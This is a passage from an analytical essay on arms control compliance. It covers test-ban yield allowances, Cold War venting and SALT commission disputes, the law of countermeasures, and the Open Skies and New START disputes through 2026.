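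The test ban let a state use its allowance without giving anything up, apart from the awkwardness of a consultation. This suits real accidents, because a state does not choose them and a penalty could reduce them only by making it more careful. But such an allowance invites abuse once a state can choose when to use it, and the only safeguard is the condition that the breach be "unintended", which the other side cannot verify. If a state must instead give something up to use the allowance, nobody needs to know its motives, because the same terms apply to planned and accidental breaches.

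Open quotas are another way to avoid the question of intent, because a state announces each exception and counts it against a fixed allowance. In the 1980s some members of Congress proposed a much lower limit on tests, combined with a small quota of larger ones. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) examined such a quota as an answer to worries about the reliability of old warheads. Negotiators of the companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions used an even simpler rule. They could not tell a weapon test from an explosion meant to dig a canal, so they agreed that any explosion at a declared weapon test site counted as a weapon test and any explosion elsewhere as a peaceful one.

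Compensation is harder to arrange between military rivals than between trading partners, who can offset a tariff with a lower tariff on something else. It is hard to say what would compensate a state for a rival's successful bomb design. A treaty could require compensation in kind, for example by lowering the limit on a state's next few tests after each breach. The size of the reduction would then depend on the measured yield, so the parties would again dispute the seismic estimates.

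### Making an allowance workable

A workable allowance needs a maximum size, even if the parties prefer not to publish it. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Police ignore a reading of 58.7, which corresponds to a 160-kiloton test, but write a ticket at 65, which corresponds to roughly 180 kilotons. The office warned that a state could still risk a test or two between those yields and blame a faulty prediction. Negotiators can limit the damage by choosing a threshold at which weapon designers would learn nothing of special value from a test slightly above it.

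The number of breaches allowed should depend on how often a state acts close to the limit. An allowance of two breaches a year is generous for a state that conducts two tests a year near 150 kilotons, but strict for one that conducts ten. A fixed number is easier to write into an agreement, but in effect it also limits how many large tests a state can conduct.

A duty to consult is of little use unless each side brings data that the other can check. The parties to the test ban could have requested consultations at any time after 1976, but they needed calibration data. Future agreements should require the parties to exchange such data when the limit takes effect, whether or not legislatures have ratified the agreement.

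Finally, detecting a pattern of breaches takes several years. Suppose one state designs its tests for 138 kilotons, as in the table, another designs for 150, and each conducts ten tests a year. If the monitoring side treats more than two breaches in a year as suspicious, it will suspect the 138-kiloton state in 30 percent of years. If it waits five years and treats 17 or more breaches as suspicious, it will wrongly suspect the 138-kiloton state about 1 percent of the time and correctly suspect the 150-kiloton state about 99 percent of the time. These figures assume that it measures yields without error. If its instruments overstate every yield by 10 percent, the 138-kiloton state will appear to be designing for 152 kilotons, and five more years of readings will make the false accusation look stronger.

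## Private inquiry before public accusation

Allowances cover only the breaches that negotiators foresaw. When a government sees signs of any other kind of breach, it can ask the other side in private before accusing it publicly. The answer works as a second check if an honest party can explain itself better than a cheater can.

The earlier example of 2,000 parties shows how much private inquiry can help. Five percent of them cheated, and 90 of the 185 alarms came from cheats. Suppose the monitoring state asks about every alarm, and honest parties give a convincing explanation 80 percent of the time while cheats manage to fake one 10 percent of the time. Then 76 honest parties and 9 cheats explain their alarms, and 81 of the 100 parties that can't are cheats. The chance that an alarm is real therefore rises from 49 percent to 81 percent if it goes unexplained, and falls to 11 percent if it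 is explained. If honest parties and cheats give the same answers, asking doesn't help tell them apart.

Asking in private also spares the 95 honest parties a public accusation, which may do lasting damage even if it proves wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union inquired privately through diplomatic notes about radioactive leaks from nuclear tests, starting in 1965, and through a permanent commission for questions about their missile agreements, starting in 1973.

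### Leaks from underground tests

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal as long as they did not spread "radioactive debris" beyond the borders of the state that conducted them. Testers could not guarantee this, because gas and dust sometimes escape through cracks in the ground. According to the National Security Archive (2013), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, some American officials had foreseen such leaks, but the negotiators never seriously discussed the phrase "radioactive debris". Moscow later took it to cover only radioactive particles, while Washington included gases as well, so the two disagreed about whether a test that leaked only gas across a border broke the treaty.

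The first dispute came after a Soviet test on 15 January 1965, when US Air Force monitors collected debris in the Far East. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, did not think the Soviets had violated the treaty, but officials at the CIA and the State Department did. On 19 January Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, what the monitors had found. He acknowledged that the testers might have miscalculated the yield or misjudged how deep to bury the device.

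Rusk had offered Moscow a way to admit a mistake without admitting bad faith. Instead, Dobrynin denied six days later that any debris had crossed the border. In a February note, the State Department insisted that it had and asked for more information about the test. Rusk's guess was probably too generous, because Soviet engineers had set off the explosion, now known as Chagan, to dig a reservoir and meant it to break the surface. But the United States gave up no evidence and no right to complain again by being generous.

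Soviet tests on 27 October 1966, of about 1.2 megatons, and on 18 December released more radioactive material. In January 1967 an American official, Foy Kohler, proposed talks to reconcile the two readings of the treaty. Dobrynin replied that his government would consider the idea, but he asked Washington to stop raising such incidents because people could use the inquiries to undermine the treaty. It is unclear whether the talks took place.

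The worst American leak came on 18 December 1970, from a test in Nevada called Baneberry. The radioactive cloud rose to 8,000 feet, and radiation reached a camp where hundreds of workers were stationed. Canada detected particles on its side of the border, so the leak was a breach even under the narrower Soviet reading of the treaty. When Dobrynin raised the matter in January, an American official handed him a note about leaks from Soviet tests that same December. Dobrynin later brought evidence that Baneberry's debris had crossed a border, and denied that the Soviet tests had released any. Canada reported its findings but made no formal protest.

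After Baneberry, the United States suspended underground testing for six months and put considerable resources into containment. Soviet tests continued to leak. In December 1971 Holsey Handyside, an American official, told a British diplomat that there had been six Soviet leaks in the past year and that the United States did not protest about all of them. It did intend to protest about a leak on 27 September, the worst since October 1966. Handyside said it also wanted to remind the Soviet Union that both sides gained from "the existing gentlemen's agreement against publicizing venting incidents".

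He may have meant a habit rather than an explicit bargain. In January 1972 a Soviet diplomat instead described it as an understanding that neither side would keep bringing up small events. Jack Matlock of the State Department's Soviet desk said that the September leak had not been small. Like the oral understanding on test yields, this one depended on size, but nobody had defined the limit.

After two large leaks from Soviet tests in the autumn of 1973, the State Department's intelligence bureau suggested a strong message. Deputy Secretary Kenneth Rush would approve only a routine protest, which the Soviets received in March 1974. By then it was hard to call the leaks accidents. The Soviets had apparently tried to reduce the amount of gas that escaped, but the department thought they should have known that some was virtually certain to cross the border.

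### What the silence protected

Soviet nuclear testing leaked radiation again in 1975, and the United States kept protesting in secret into the mid-1980s. Washington acknowledged the protests only in May 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster had drawn attention to Soviet radiation.

The case for silence is that it kept a secondary problem from destroying a valuable treaty. Neither government went back to testing in the atmosphere, where the two had set off more than 550 nuclear explosions before 1963. But there is little sign that either wanted to, so the treaty would probably have survived some embarrassment. Handyside told the British that Washington protested partly to have a record to show Congress and partly to encourage better containment, which would reduce opposition to "all nuclear testing". This suggests that silence was also meant to limit that opposition, since it protected underground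 testing at least as much as it protected the treaty.

It is less clear whether publicity would have made the Soviets more careful. The American record suggests it can help, since Baneberry was front-page news and a long effort to contain tests followed. But that test had endangered American workers, and the government had to answer to voters. Moscow faced no comparable public pressure. Foreign newspapers had covered the Soviet leaks of January 1965 and October 1966, and another leak came less than two months after the second. Foreign publicity would probably have achieved only a little, though the private notes achieved no more.

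The private exchange was also a poor way to distinguish accidents from indifference. Soviet diplomats denied nearly every leak, large or small, so their denials carried no information. The two governments had no agreed definition of debris, no exchange of measurements and no regular meeting at which to raise unanswered questions again.

### A permanent place to ask

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for those missiles. The ABM Treaty also provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, a body of Soviet and American officials to deal with compliance. An official American history, *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), traces the idea to the opening round in 1969, when both sides expected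 questions to arise under any agreement they reached.

The commission's mandate covered questions of compliance "and related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about something odd without alleging a breach. Each side could also volunteer information to reassure the other, and the commission could discuss unintended interference with national technical means, the satellites and other sensors that each side used to watch the other. It had no power to rule on anything. It spent most of its time working out detailed procedures.

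The commissioners of the Standing Consultative Commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either could call an extra session. The commission's minutes (Standing Consultative Commission, 1974) record how it finished the procedures for dismantling old launchers. The Soviet side telephoned at 10:30 one evening in June to say that Moscow had replied, and the two commissioners initialled the documents early the next morning. Their press releases did not mention the procedures, and they agreed not to reveal the time of day in case reporters wondered why they had met at night.

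The commission's proceedings could become public only if both commissioners consented. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, defended this rule in September 1979 at a closed hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose transcript was published as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He argued that privacy let the two sides clear up ambiguous situations before outsiders concluded that the agreements were collapsing. His successor, Robert Buchheim, thought the Soviets would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to such language in public. Graybeal added that either government could still publish results if it wished, without its commissioner's consent.

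### From an intelligence finding to a question

The United States reviewed possible violations in several stages before raising them with the Soviets, according to a Defense Department paper that Connor (1976) passed on in *SALT Compliance*, a White House memorandum. Intelligence analysts first compared what they had seen with the text of the agreements. Possible problems went to a working group from the State Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the arms control agency and the National Security Council staff, which decided whether they really raised a question of compliance. Important cases, and those on which the group disagreed, went to a panel of more senior officials. The president made the final decision on whether to ask Moscow, and whether to do so through the commission or through diplomats.

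The review could catch false alarms before they became accusations. In 1975 American officials examined signs that the Soviets might have used something like a laser to blind American satellites, which would have broken both agreements. They concluded that the satellites had detected large fires along broken gas pipelines. The press later reported the incident as a Soviet violation anyway, and officials had to explain the fires in public.

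Reviews took time, and a question could reveal secrets. If American officials asked about a particular radar, the Soviets would learn that the United States could detect its signals. Graybeal considered Soviet uncertainty about American sensors one of the best deterrents to cheating, and he warned against letting the Soviets use the commission to reduce it. But he knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had stopped the United States from raising an issue. Buchheim said officials also avoided trivial questions and ones that would take more intelligence effort than they were worth. Otherwise, they decided case by case.

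### The silos and the radar

The first suspicion concerned new missile silos. The Interim Agreement forbade the parties to start building fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, but in early 1973 the United States saw the Soviets digging additional silos of a different design. President Nixon raised the matter with General Secretary Brezhnev in Washington that June, soon after the commission's first session opened. The Soviets replied that the silos would house launch-control posts, from which crews fire missiles in other silos.

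At first the Americans had no way to confirm this. As more silos appeared near older control posts, analysts came to accept the explanation, but they worried that the Soviets might later convert the new silos to hold missiles. If the pattern had spread to the whole Soviet force, there could have been about 150 such silos. The United States raised the issue in the commission in early 1975 and got the same answer. The Soviets would not agree to a visible design change that would rule out conversion, so the question stayed open until early 1977, when the United States closed it because the silos were in fact serving as control posts. Soviet assurances had not changed in four years, but additional intelligence had made them believable.

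The second case concerned the radar of a Soviet air-defence system that Americans called the SA-5. The ABM Treaty barred both sides from testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range missiles, because a state could otherwise turn its aircraft defences into a forbidden missile defence. In 1973 American sensors detected a signal like the SA-5's during Soviet missile tests. By early 1975 analysts were reasonably confident that the radar was tracking missiles in flight, and the United States raised the matter that February.

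The Soviets answered in the spring that they had tested no air-defence radar in this way and that the treaty did not prohibit using such radars as measuring instruments on a test range. In April 1972 the United States had announced, in a statement that did not bind the Soviets, that it would not object to radars used for that purpose. Graybeal thought this statement might have hurt the American case. But the signals had stopped in late February, soon after the Americans raised the question. In April the Americans said they assumed both sides now agreed that such use would be improper, and closed the case.

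Nobody outside the Soviet government knew why the radar had stopped. The Soviets may have wanted to avoid a quarrel, or they may already have had the data they needed. The Defense Department said they could have been making legitimate measurements, trying to upgrade the SA-5, or collecting data for a new missile defence. Stopping mattered more for the treaty than the explanation did, because the Soviets would have needed many more tests to give the SA-5 a real capability against missiles. The United States could accept an implausible answer because it could see whether the activity resumed.

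### Forty-one late launchers

The clearest breach involved the dismantling procedures that the commissioners had initialled. The Interim Agreement let the Soviets have more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if they removed an older launcher for each additional one. Dismantling had to begin by the time the replacement submarine started its sea trials, and for launchers on land it had to end within four months. Crews had to remove the doors, launch tubes and other equipment from each silo, then leave it open for six months before filling it in, which gave satellites time to photograph it.

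The system worked well in 1975. American analysts expected the Soviets to report 6 launchers above the 740 mark. The Soviets reported 23, the Americans checked, and the Soviet figure was right. Exceeding the mark was not a breach, because the Soviets had already begun dismantling 34 older launchers.

By early 1976, the Soviets had missed the deadline to finish dismantling 41 of 51 launchers. The United States decided to complain, but the Soviets admitted the delay first. They gave technical reasons and promised to finish by 1 June. They also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until the dismantling was finished. This remedy suited the breach because it stopped the backlog from growing without requiring the United States to exceed any limit.

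Accounts differ on whether the Soviets met the new deadline. According to the State Department's 1979 report on compliance, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reprinted, they met both conditions. The columnist Jack Anderson wrote that Moscow had lied in June and that American agencies found the launchers intact until October. A September memorandum in the CIA's *US Posture Toward Soviets on SALT Compliance Issues* (1976) does not fully support either version. It records that the Soviets had met the "major requirements" but that Washington had not told them they were in full compliance and wanted to discuss the details further. The State Department report itself mentions minor discrepancies at some sites.

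Graybeal called this a clear violation of the procedures, the only one he knew of. But he and the CIA's Raymond McCrory denied that the Soviets had exceeded the limits of the Interim Agreement, because the late launchers could no longer fire missiles. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether breaking rules that defined the agreement's requirements was at least a technical breach of the agreement. It was under the definitions used here, since the Soviets broke a detailed rule but left the purpose of the limit intact. The Americans had helped to create the problem by proposing very rigorous rules when they had no launchers of their own to dismantle. Graybeal said the Soviets had accepted about 80 percent of those rules.

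### A Soviet complaint that took six years

The Soviets also used the commission to complain. Their most serious complaint was about the shelters that the United States put over its Minuteman missile silos while crews poured concrete or welded. Both agreements banned deliberate concealment that impeded national technical means, although they did not require changes to existing construction practices. The Americans had used shelters of up to 65 square metres since 1962. The new ones covered about 250 square metres, and between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for up to four weeks.

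The Soviet Union objected through diplomats in 1973 and in the commission in January 1975. The United States replied that the shelters only kept out the weather. In early 1977 it cut their size by almost half, but the Soviets said the shelters still blocked the view. The complaint became more pressing during the negotiations on a second treaty, SALT II, because the two sides would have to distinguish missiles with one warhead from missiles with several. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and SALT II banned any that impeded verification.

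The American response here resembles the Soviet responses that American critics found suspicious. The United States insisted that its conduct was legal, changed it in part, and finally stopped without admitting a breach. The Soviets did much the same after spreading a large net over a silo at a test range in 1977. They maintained that the agreement did not apply to the net and later took it down. In both cases the accused government could satisfy the other side without giving up much or admitting a violation.

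### How the cases ended

The table lists the eight issues that the United States raised and the main Soviet ones, based mostly on the State Department's report.

| Complaint | First raised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **By the United States** | | |
| New Soviet silos | June 1973 | Explained; closed in early 1977 |
| SS-19 missile too large | January 1975 | Moved to the SALT II negotiations |
| Growing concealment of weapons work | Early 1975 | Stopped growing; closed in April 1975 |
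| SA-5 radar | February 1975 | Stopped; closed in April 1975 |
| New radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula | December 1975 | Explained; the sides agreed which test ranges counted |
| Late dismantling of launchers | Early 1976 | Corrected during 1976 |
| Net over a test silo | After early 1977 | Stopped |
| Inaccurate report on dismantled test launchers | After July 1974 | The United States asked for more care in future |
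| **By the Soviet Union** | | |
| Shelters over Minuteman silos | 1973 | Reduced in 1977, stopped in 1979 |
| 177 abandoned Atlas and Titan launchers | Early 1975 | Explained; SALT II exempted them |
| Large American radars | 1975 and 1978 | Explained |
| Dismantling of a missile-defence site in Montana | After late 1974 | Explained with photographs |
| Press reports about the commission's work | 1975 | No agreement |

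The SS-19 is the one important case that neither an explanation nor a change of conduct settled. In 1972 the Americans had tried to stop the Soviets from replacing small missiles with much bigger ones, but the Soviets refused to define a "heavy" missile by its size. The United States then announced its own definition on the last day of the talks, and the Soviets made clear that they disagreed. The SS-19 was about 50 percent larger in volume than the missile it replaced, which made it heavy under the American definition, but deploying it did not violate the agreement. SALT II, which never came into force, used the SS-19 as the upper limit for "light" missiles.

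The commission therefore succeeded mostly where an explanation was enough or the remedy was easy. A country gives up far less by switching off a radar, removing a net or finishing a demolition job than by abandoning a new missile. In the 1970s the commission never had to deal with anything as hard to undo as the giant radar that the Soviets later built near Krasnoyarsk.

### Whether the commission excused violations

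Buchheim told the senators that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the questionable practice or new information had allayed American concerns. This overstates the record, because the SS-19 fits neither description, and the report on test launchers ended only with a request to be more careful. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first secretary of defense, had strayed further from the evidence in the opposite direction, writing in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviets had flagrantly and contemptuously violated their treaties. Graybeal thought Laird had stretched the facts considerably. The documented breach is a missed deadline, and the purpose of an air-defence radar remains in doubt.

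Senator John Glenn feared that an administration that had spent millions of dollars promoting SALT II would be reluctant to report violations soon afterwards. Graybeal answered that an agreement's supporters have the strongest reason to clear up a suspicion, because an unresolved one eventually destroys the agreement. The record partly supports both views. The United States raised several issues in 1975 while it was negotiating SALT II, and even complained about the inaccurate report on test launchers, which had no strategic importance. But the CIA memorandum of September 1976 shows officials avoiding any agenda item labelled "compliance". As the memorandum's author understood it, they did this partly so that they could tell anyone who asked that they were not discussing compliance with the Soviets.

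A government needs separate rules for what it keeps private with the other party and what it keeps from its own legislature. Six congressional committees received the understandings reached in the commission, but not the minutes of the American working group that decided which questions to drop. The Intelligence Committee had access to the monitoring reports, but the other senators had to trust officials who wanted the treaty to succeed. Muskie pointed out that the public would sooner believe a specific charge than a general assurance if nobody had answered the charge specifically.

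The government began to answer such charges in February 1978, when it published an account of the disputes. The Soviets objected the next month that this broke the commission's privacy, but they did not formally raise the matter again, and the commission was holding its sixteenth session when Graybeal and Buchheim testified. Publishing the results after a case had closed did not stop the private talks, which suggests that the governments could have disclosed more about the radioactive leaks.

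Nearly all of this evidence comes from American officials. The two main witnesses had run the American side of the commission, and the executive branch removed passages from the transcript before publication. The Defense Department wrote its 1976 paper to answer criticism from Congress, and President Ford noted on it that it "may answer responsible critics". Critics such as Anderson also relied on American intelligence, in his case leaked documents. Soviet records might show whether American questions changed Soviet decisions about the radar or the launchers, and might also require changes to the lower half of the table. The State Department reported that it had explained the radar on Shemya Island in Alaska, but wrote only that it believed it had eliminated Soviet concern.

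## Limited and reversible reprisals

Private questions end a dispute only if the accused government explains itself or changes what it is doing. If it does neither, the injured side must accept the breach or impose a penalty for it. Fred Iklé studied this choice in 1960 at RAND, an American research institute. He later headed the arms control agency, where he complained about the test ban's allowance for mistakes.

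### What follows detection

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a state from cheating only if the state also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He discussed four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration.

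In January 1961 Fred Iklé put the question of how to respond to violations to a wider public in a *Foreign Affairs* article called "After Detection—What?". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) recounts that Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would be hard to sustain because they might endanger the injured government's other policies. Merely undoing the violator's gain would give it little to fear, which he summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures seemed likely to deter better, but the injured state would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

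Whether restoration deters depends on how much the violator values the agreement. In the launcher example, with a detection probability of 90 percent and an open race after each detection, cheating brings A an average of 1.4 points. If A values mutual compliance at 3, it does better by complying. If A values it at only 1, the same as an open race, it gains on average by cheating unless detection is certain. Iklé seems to have been thinking of this second kind of violator. To deter it, B would have to impose an extra loss of about 0.45 points after each detection, or 4 points if it detected only half the violations.

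After an accidental breach, punitive measures cost just as much and deter nothing, while restoring the balance protects the injured side whatever the cause.

### Which replies are lawful

A state that responds to a breach by ceasing to comply also breaks the agreement unless international law justifies its response. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides one justification. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a "material breach", the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty with many members, a member specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty only between itself and the violator. A state that invokes a material breach must normally give three months' notice.

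This definition does not depend on intent. If a clerk's mistake leaves A with 104 launchers for a month, A violates the central limit, and on a literal reading B could end the agreement. But the breach is probably not material if A deliberately sends its notices two days late to see whether B is watching.

The International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out separate rules on when a state is responsible for a breach and what the injured state may do about it. The commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Under these rules, a state is responsible for its officials' actions even when they disobey orders, and intent matters only if the particular obligation makes it relevant.

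International law excuses some accidental violations on grounds of force majeure or distress. Force majeure applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes compliance materially impossible, as when an earthquake destroys a plant needed to dismantle missiles. Distress applies when someone has no other reasonable way to save lives, as when a pilot in a storm lands at a closed airfield. Neither applies if the state caused the situation. A state controls its own records, so a clerk's mistake in them is no excuse. A test designed for 150 kilotons that yields 160 would probably not qualify either, since the testers knew the risk.

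Most accidental breaches therefore remain breaches, and the injured state may answer them with a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that the law permits as a temporary reply. Lawyers now mostly keep the word "reprisal" for acts in war. The injured state must first call on the other state to comply, then announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights at once. Under Article 49 of the International Law Commission's text, it may only stop performing its own obligations towards the violator "for the time being", and only to induce compliance. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, easy to reverse, and it must stop once the violator complies. The treaty remains in force throughout, which is why the Commission distinguishes countermeasures from ending a treaty.

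Intent can affect what counts as a proportionate countermeasure, because proportionality depends partly on the gravity of the breach, and an honest mistake is arguably less grave. But a state that erred by accident gets more protection from the rule that countermeasures must end once the breach is corrected. Under the model in which punishment lasts a fixed time, it would have to wait out the full period even after correcting its mistake.

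After a false alarm the comparison reverses. A has no violation to stop, so B's countermeasure could last indefinitely, while a fixed punishment phase would at least expire. The commission's commentary puts this risk on B, because a state that takes countermeasures after wrongly judging another to be in breach commits a wrong itself. But arms control treaties rarely give a court the power to decide who was wrong, so two governments can each describe their own non-compliance as a lawful reply to the other's.

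### Matching limits under Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. The Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty* describes how Russian aircraft photographed the United States under the treaty, including one that flew over Washington at midday with American permission.

The dispute began with two Russian restrictions on flights. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily defended territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 km. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight* reports that the United States said this was about half the distance needed to cover the area. Russia also closed a corridor 10 km wide along its border with South Ossetia and Abkhazia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. The treaty kept flights 10 km away from the border of any state that was not a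 member, and Russia regards the two regions as independent states. Neither restriction was an accident. The Kaliningrad limit was a deliberate policy, and whether the corridor was a breach depended on a territorial dispute.

Washington objected in the treaty's consultative commission and in bilateral meetings, and in June 2017 it formally accused Russia of a violation. It then restricted Russian flights over Alaska and Hawaii. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser relayed a report that flights over Hawaii would be limited to 900 km, about half the distance Russia had flown there in October. American officials told RFE/RL (2017) that they would lift the limits if Russia returned to compliance.

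The Council on Foreign Relations' *Taking Stock of the Treaty on Open Skies* had said that Russia might either ease its restrictions or retaliate. At first Russia retaliated. The Moscow Times reported that from 1 January 2018 it would cut the number of airbases open to American observation flights, and that it gave the American limits as its reason. The two governments had begun to retaliate against each other, although each step was small and concerned only flights.

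In September 2018 Andrea Thompson, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that Russia had recently resolved one violation and seemed willing to resolve another, but would not discuss Kaliningrad (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*). The timing suggests the reprisals may have helped, but the US had also been pressing Russia through diplomats. In March 2020 the Deep Cuts Commission's *How to fix, preserve and strengthen the Open Skies Treaty* still listed Kaliningrad and the Georgian border as the treaty's two major problems.

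The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty on 22 May 2020 and left six months later. Withdrawal was lawful under the treaty, but it was not a countermeasure, because it gave Russia no incentive to comply and could not easily be undone. Russia asked the remaining members, most of them American allies, to guarantee that they would not pass their images to Washington. It did not get these assurances and left on 18 December 2021.

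### Staged withholding under New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Both sides agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the dispute started when the United States wanted to resume them.

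| Date | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Refuses an inspection and exempts all its sites | Had declared itself ready to host Russian inspectors |
| November 2022 | Postpones a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission | Asks for a new date |
| January 2023 | Denies any violation | Reports to Congress that Russia is in breach |
| 21 February 2023 | Announces that it is suspending the treaty | |
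| 28 February 2023 | Gives formal notice and stops sending treaty notifications | Keeps sending its own |
| 30 March 2023 | Does not send its half-yearly data | Withholds its own data |
| 15 May 2023 | | Publishes its own totals voluntarily |
| 1 June 2023 | | Withholds notifications and missile test data, and bars inspectors |

The table is based on the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) and a legal journal's account, *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

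Russia first justified refusing inspections by citing a treaty clause that allowed temporary exemptions. It argued that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors out. Washington replied that the clause applied to problems at particular sites, not a whole country, and that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from travelling. At this stage the two governments were still arguing over the text of the treaty, as their predecessors had in the 1970s.

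Moscow's case for suspension went much further. Russia accused the United States of a material breach, partly for exceeding the numerical limits but mainly for seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine, which it said contradicted the treaty's preamble. Washington denied any breach and called the suspension legally invalid. No court ever decided whether Russia was free to stop admitting inspectors and sending data, or whether every missing notification was a further violation.

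The American reply followed the law of countermeasures closely. Washington told Moscow about each measure in advance, said it would reverse them all if Russia complied, and withheld only what Russia was already withholding. It continued to observe the numerical limits, and it kept announcing missile launches and major exercises, as separate agreements of 1988 and 1989 required. Withholding missile test data, one of its four countermeasures, hardly counted as one, because the treaty required the exchange only after the two sides agreed on the number of launches, and they had not.

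The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, also said that the measures would deny Russia the benefits of a treaty it refused to obey. The law does not recognise this reason, which is closer to Iklé's idea of restoration than to inducement. On 2 June 2023 a State Department official said that Moscow had refused to change course in talks the week before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*.

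Russia did not resume inspections, data exchanges or commission meetings, but it continued to promise to observe the numerical limits. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But it judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it "by a small number" at times.

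In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia had reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so a single submarine returning from long maintenance and reloading its missiles could have put it over. The inspections would have helped to settle such doubts. In up to ten of them each year, inspectors chose one missile and compared its warheads with the declared number. Ten random choices would have had an 89 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile if Russia had overloaded one in five, and a 40 percent chance if it had overloaded one in twenty.

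Without declarations or inspections, the United States could no longer measure the possible small excess and had only intelligence to go on. Russia declined to discuss the matter in December 2024. The State Department called the possible excess a serious compliance concern but did not find that Russia's conduct threatened national security, and the United States in effect tolerated it.

### Restraint without a treaty

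New START expired on 5 February 2026, as the parties had already used the single five-year extension it allowed. In September 2025, Putin had proposed that both sides keep to the treaty's limits for at least another year. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), Washington never formally answered, so Moscow considered both sides free to choose their next steps.

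On the day New START expired, Trump wrote that the United States should negotiate a better treaty "rather than extend" the old one. On 11 February, Russian officials said that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The next day a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman told TASS (2026) that Moscow's position had not changed. The two statements are compatible because a state can keep to a limit it no longer considers binding. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

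Six months later there was no sign of such talks. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported on 5 August that Washington had declined to discuss keeping the limits and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026) reported that on 20 October the Kremlin's spokesman called for urgent negotiations. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they set no date and announced no arms control talks.

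Only a conditional Russian promise remains, and nobody can inspect Russia's compliance with it. Neither government has to give the other data, so a false alarm about new deployments would be harder to correct than at any time since the 1970s.

### What the reprisals achieved

Reprisals did little to restore compliance under either treaty. Russia corrected only one violation under Open Skies, and reprisals may have contributed to that, but they restored no compliance under New START. Patience also failed under New START. The United States kept sending notifications for three months in the spring of 2023 while Russia sent none, and Russia did not respond.

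One reason is that the American measures took away things Russia hardly used. Russia had not asked to send inspectors to the United States since February 2020, so barring them in June 2023 had little effect. A reply in kind is easy to defend as proportionate, but it works only if the violator values what it loses. Washington could have threatened something Russia valued more, such as the warhead limit, but that would have put at risk the part of the treaty both sides were apparently still observing.

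The case that reprisals hastened collapse is stronger for Open Skies than for New START, because Russia answered the American limits on Open Skies with new ones. Even there, the American withdrawal reflected a wider disenchantment with treaties that Russia was violating, and the United States had left the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles the year before. The reprisals under New START could not have shortened the treaty's life, since its end date was fixed. They might have made a successor less likely, but the war in Ukraine and the growth of China's arsenal are more convincing explanations for the lack of one. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs considers the treaty to have effectively ended when Russia suspended its participation, before any American countermeasure.

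New START is better described as a frozen dispute. The United States responded in stages and kept to the limits, so the only way left for either side to escalate was to build up its forces. That probably helped preserve the limits for three years, although Russia had already announced, before Washington withheld anything, that it would respect them, and may have had its own reasons, such as the cost of an arms race during a war.

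Both cases involved deliberate policies, so they are weak evidence of how reversible reprisals would work after an accident. The late dismantling of Soviet launchers in 1976 is better evidence, because the American demand that Moscow hold back new submarines gave it a reason to hurry and lapsed once the work was done.

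## Violations that tolerance let through

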